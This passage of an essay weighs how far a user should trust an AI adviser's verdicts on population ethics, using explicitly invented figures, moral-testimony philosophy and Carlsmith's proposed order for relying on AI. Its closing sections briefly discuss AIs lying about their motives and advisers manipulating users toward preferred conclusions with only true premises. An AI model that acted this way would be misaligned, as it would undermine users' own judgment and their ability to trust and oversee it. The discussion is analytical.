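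### Trusting AI wherever methods converge

Bentham's Bulldog ends the Forethought post by proposing that we get AI to do philosophy in several ways and trust the results where they agree. The methods include better versions of today's chatbots, the escalating ladder and the contest between epistemic rules. Bentham's Bulldog argues that similar answers from "very different approaches" would be evidence that those approaches were tracking the truth.

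Agreement between the approaches is stronger evidence the more the approaches differ. All of them would probably start with models that learned from human writing, and the ladder also starts with human graders. Suppose, with invented figures, that each method has a 25% chance of reasoning well about populations, in which case it is right 90% of the time. Otherwise it repeats the most common answer in its training text, say "yes". Overall, each method answers "yes" 97.5% of the time if "yes" is right and 77.5% of the time if it is wrong, so one "yes" multiplies the odds that "yes" is right by about 1.26. Even if the methods are otherwise independent, three of them agreeing on "yes" would raise the user's confidence in it only from 50% to 67%.

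A "no" would be much stronger evidence. A method would answer "no" 22.5% of the time if "no" was right and 2.5% of the time if it was wrong. That is a ratio of 9, so a single "no" would make the user 90% confident that "no" is right. (If methods that fell back on the training text still answered "no" one time in ten, the ratio would be 3.) Agreement should therefore count most when it goes against what most people have written. It isn't obvious which answer to the population question does so.

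The proposal might also be no help on this question. Bentham's Bulldog expects that AIs resembling very sharp philosophers would be as far from agreeing on the hardest questions as philosophers are. The rule would still help us decide when to withhold trust, because when two methods contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### How confident the user should be

All the inputs to this calculation are invented. The user starts at 50%, and there is a one in four chance that the adviser's skill on answerable questions carries over to population ethics. As before, this makes the adviser 60% likely to be right, so its "yes" has a ratio of 1.5. Nine other models also answer "yes", but if the models' errors have an average correlation of 0.6, this raises the ratio only to 1.88. She doesn't also multiply by the adviser's record, because she already used it to give each "yes" a ratio of 1.5.

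She counts the consistency check as 1.1 instead of 1.19, since capable models tend to be consistent anyway. The argument is valid, readers rate the cases for "yes" and "no" equally, and it is too early to ask about endorsement, so none of these changes the total. The combined ratio is 1.88 × 1.1, or 2.07, which takes her to 67%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Less favourable value | Confidence in "yes" | More favourable value | Confidence in "yes" |
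|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 20% | 34% | 80% | 89% |
| Chance that skill carries over | 0 | 52% | 1 in 2 | 81% |
| Correlation of models' errors | 0.8 | 64% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Ratio for consistency | 1 | 65% | 1.2 | 69% |

Her starting confidence matters most, and it depends on what she thinks of the premises. She should use the figure she wrote down before talking to the adviser, because otherwise she may count its persuasiveness twice.

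Of the inputs about the AI, the chance that skill carries over affects the result most. If it is zero, each "yes" has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't matter how many models agree or how independent they are. If it is one in two and the correlation between the models' errors is only 0.2, her confidence reaches about 96%. Nobody has measured this chance for population ethics. The calculation also assumes that the models have no shared lean towards "yes". With the lean from the previous example and no credit for the other nine models, her confidence would be 58%.

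So a user who began undecided could reasonably lean towards "yes" while expecting to be wrong about a third of the time. A user who began by giving "yes" a 20% chance, because she finds it obvious that B is worse than A, should raise that probability but still think "no" more likely.

### Four ways to use the answer

The user needs to trust the adviser least when she uses it as a source of arguments that she assesses herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window. The person who looks out doesn't have to trust the person who pointed. Landes and colleagues also imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think again about a draft, and she finds a real mistake, although the colleague knew nothing about it. The user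 can likewise learn from the arguments of an unreliable adviser. This approach suits high-stakes decisions if she has time to think and can follow the arguments.

People may find this harder than it sounds. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200. A chatbot then recommended the selfish option. A recommendation with only a summary of the facts moved people about 7 points towards that option on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons, such as the laptop's hurt feelings, moved people about 7 points away from it. In another experiment, it made no detectable difference whether the chatbot had just given sensible advice or had told people to fix problems at work with interpretive dance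 and potted plants.

Most people could think of the reasons for taking the extra $100 on their own, so the adviser's arguments may matter more on an unfamiliar subject like population ethics. But a user who believes she is weighing those arguments may just be following the adviser's recommendation. She can guard against this by asking for the best arguments on both sides, without the adviser's own view, and making up her mind before she asks for its answer.

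She can also treat the "yes" as a reason to be less certain. This is most useful when the stakes are high and she was very sure of "no". Suppose she gave "yes" a 5% chance. The ratio of 2.07 raises that to about 10%, which can be enough to change what she should do. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) defends a moderate form of moral hedging, in which a person weighs each moral theory's reasons by their strength and the theory's probability. Say the choice matters 15 times as much if "yes" is right as it does if "no" is right. At 5%, "yes" gets a weight of 0.05 × 15, or 0.75, compared with 0.95 for "no". At 10%, it gets 1.5 compared with 0.9, so she should switch.

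That also makes this use riskier than it looks, because an adviser could change her decision without convincing her that "yes" is probable. The total view is especially likely to have this effect, since it gives enormous importance to vast populations. Philosophers also disagree about whether the importance different theories give to a choice can be measured on one scale.

If she has to act soon, she can use the answer to justify a reversible step. Suppose acting on a right "yes" gains 10 units of value and acting on a wrong one loses 30. At 67% confidence, she should expect to lose about 3 (6.7 − 9.9), so she should wait. If she can undo the step before a mistake loses more than 5, she should expect to gain about 5 (6.7 − 1.7). A yearly donation is reversible in this sense, but a bequest usually isn't. Policies that change who exists are mostly irreversible, however small the first step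 is.

The most demanding use is to treat the answer as a verdict and follow it. This is easiest to justify when she has no time to think, the stakes are low and mistakes are easy to correct. For larger decisions, the adviser must do more than be right more often than she is. A post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that a sensible person's wrong decisions are limited in how bad they will be, whereas a machine's can be far worse. Suppose a human adviser is wrong 30% of the time and each mistake does 1 unit of harm, for an average of 0.3 per decision. If an AI is wrong only 10% of the time, but one in ten of its mistakes does 50 units of harm and the rest do 1, its average is about 0.6. An essay from Forethought raises further worries about handing high-stakes moral decisions to AIs, including that this could enable power grabs or make mistakes permanent.

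### Deferring on moral questions

Some philosophers think it is a kind of mistake to follow even a reliable adviser's moral verdict. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) gives the example of someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her so. That seems odd, though nobody would object if she took the friend's word that animals can suffer.

Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in their own words and work out what to think about a similar case. People usually can't acquire these abilities by taking someone's word, just as they can't learn to swim from a description. Hills also thinks understanding matters for the moral worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right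 thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. She still accepts some deference, because some people judge so badly that they would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on someone's word may be less than ideal, but doubts that people would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the listener takes part instead of just deferring.

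In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to follow a moral expert. He thinks deference seems odd because of the emotions that go with moral judgements. We expect someone to be moved by an animal's pain, for example, and not only by the thought that hurting it is wrong for some reason. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, shows how defenders and critics of deference could both be partly right. Perhaps people should almost always defer when finding out for themselves would be burdensome, even though it would have been better to know without deferring.

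Hills's point about understanding applies to an AI adviser as much as to a friend, since a bare "yes" explains nothing. But the user can question an AI for as long as she likes and test her understanding on new cases, for example by changing the welfare levels and predicting what the AI's argument implies. The point about moral worth seems less important when a government is choosing a policy that affects billions of people, who presumably care more about whether the decision is right than about whether the officials understood it.

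Enoch's argument applies only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the user is. On the invented figures, the adviser alone is right 60% of the time. If she would be right half the time on her own, following it would cut her risk of error from 50% to 40%. If she would be right 70% of the time, following it would raise that risk from 30% to 40%. Patients can defer to doctors because there is evidence that doctors know more about medicine. The checks provide much weaker evidence that the adviser knows more than she does about populations.

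A user who follows an AI's advice may also have nobody to share responsibility with. In the talk *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considered whether someone who trusts moral testimony can pass blame, or requests for justification, back to the speaker. That is possible with a friend, but a chatbot can't be held to account in the same way.

### Which questions can wait

Carlsmith suggests an order in which people could come to rely on AIs for philosophy. They would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, for instance by killing people or lying about their motives. Recognising that such behaviour is unacceptable doesn't take sophisticated philosophy. These AIs would then help with work that doesn't require very close agreement with human judgement, such as experiments on making AI safer. He thinks, more controversially, that this includes much of the conceptual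 work, such as building the case that a new system is safe to deploy.

People would then use these AIs to work out how to handle questions where subtle differences from human judgement matter, such as policies for settling space. The AIs might help build others that match human judgement more closely, or find ways to give human thinking a larger role. The population question could mostly wait until this stage, as long as no decision before then permanently fixed the size of future populations.

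Carlsmith worries that people can't put off dealing with manipulation, because most of the advanced AIs they use for the early work will already be able to manipulate them. It is also unclear what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing obviously does, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and an AI may not be able to ask people to decide if there is no time or the situation is too complicated to explain. People may therefore need AIs to judge correctly what counts as manipulation before they have a good way to check those judgments.

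This affects the user even if she only wants arguments to assess for herself. She would be harder to steer if she wrote down her own view first and got the case for "no" from another company's model. But an adviser that could accurately predict her reactions might still lead her to the conclusion it preferred, using only true premises and valid steps.
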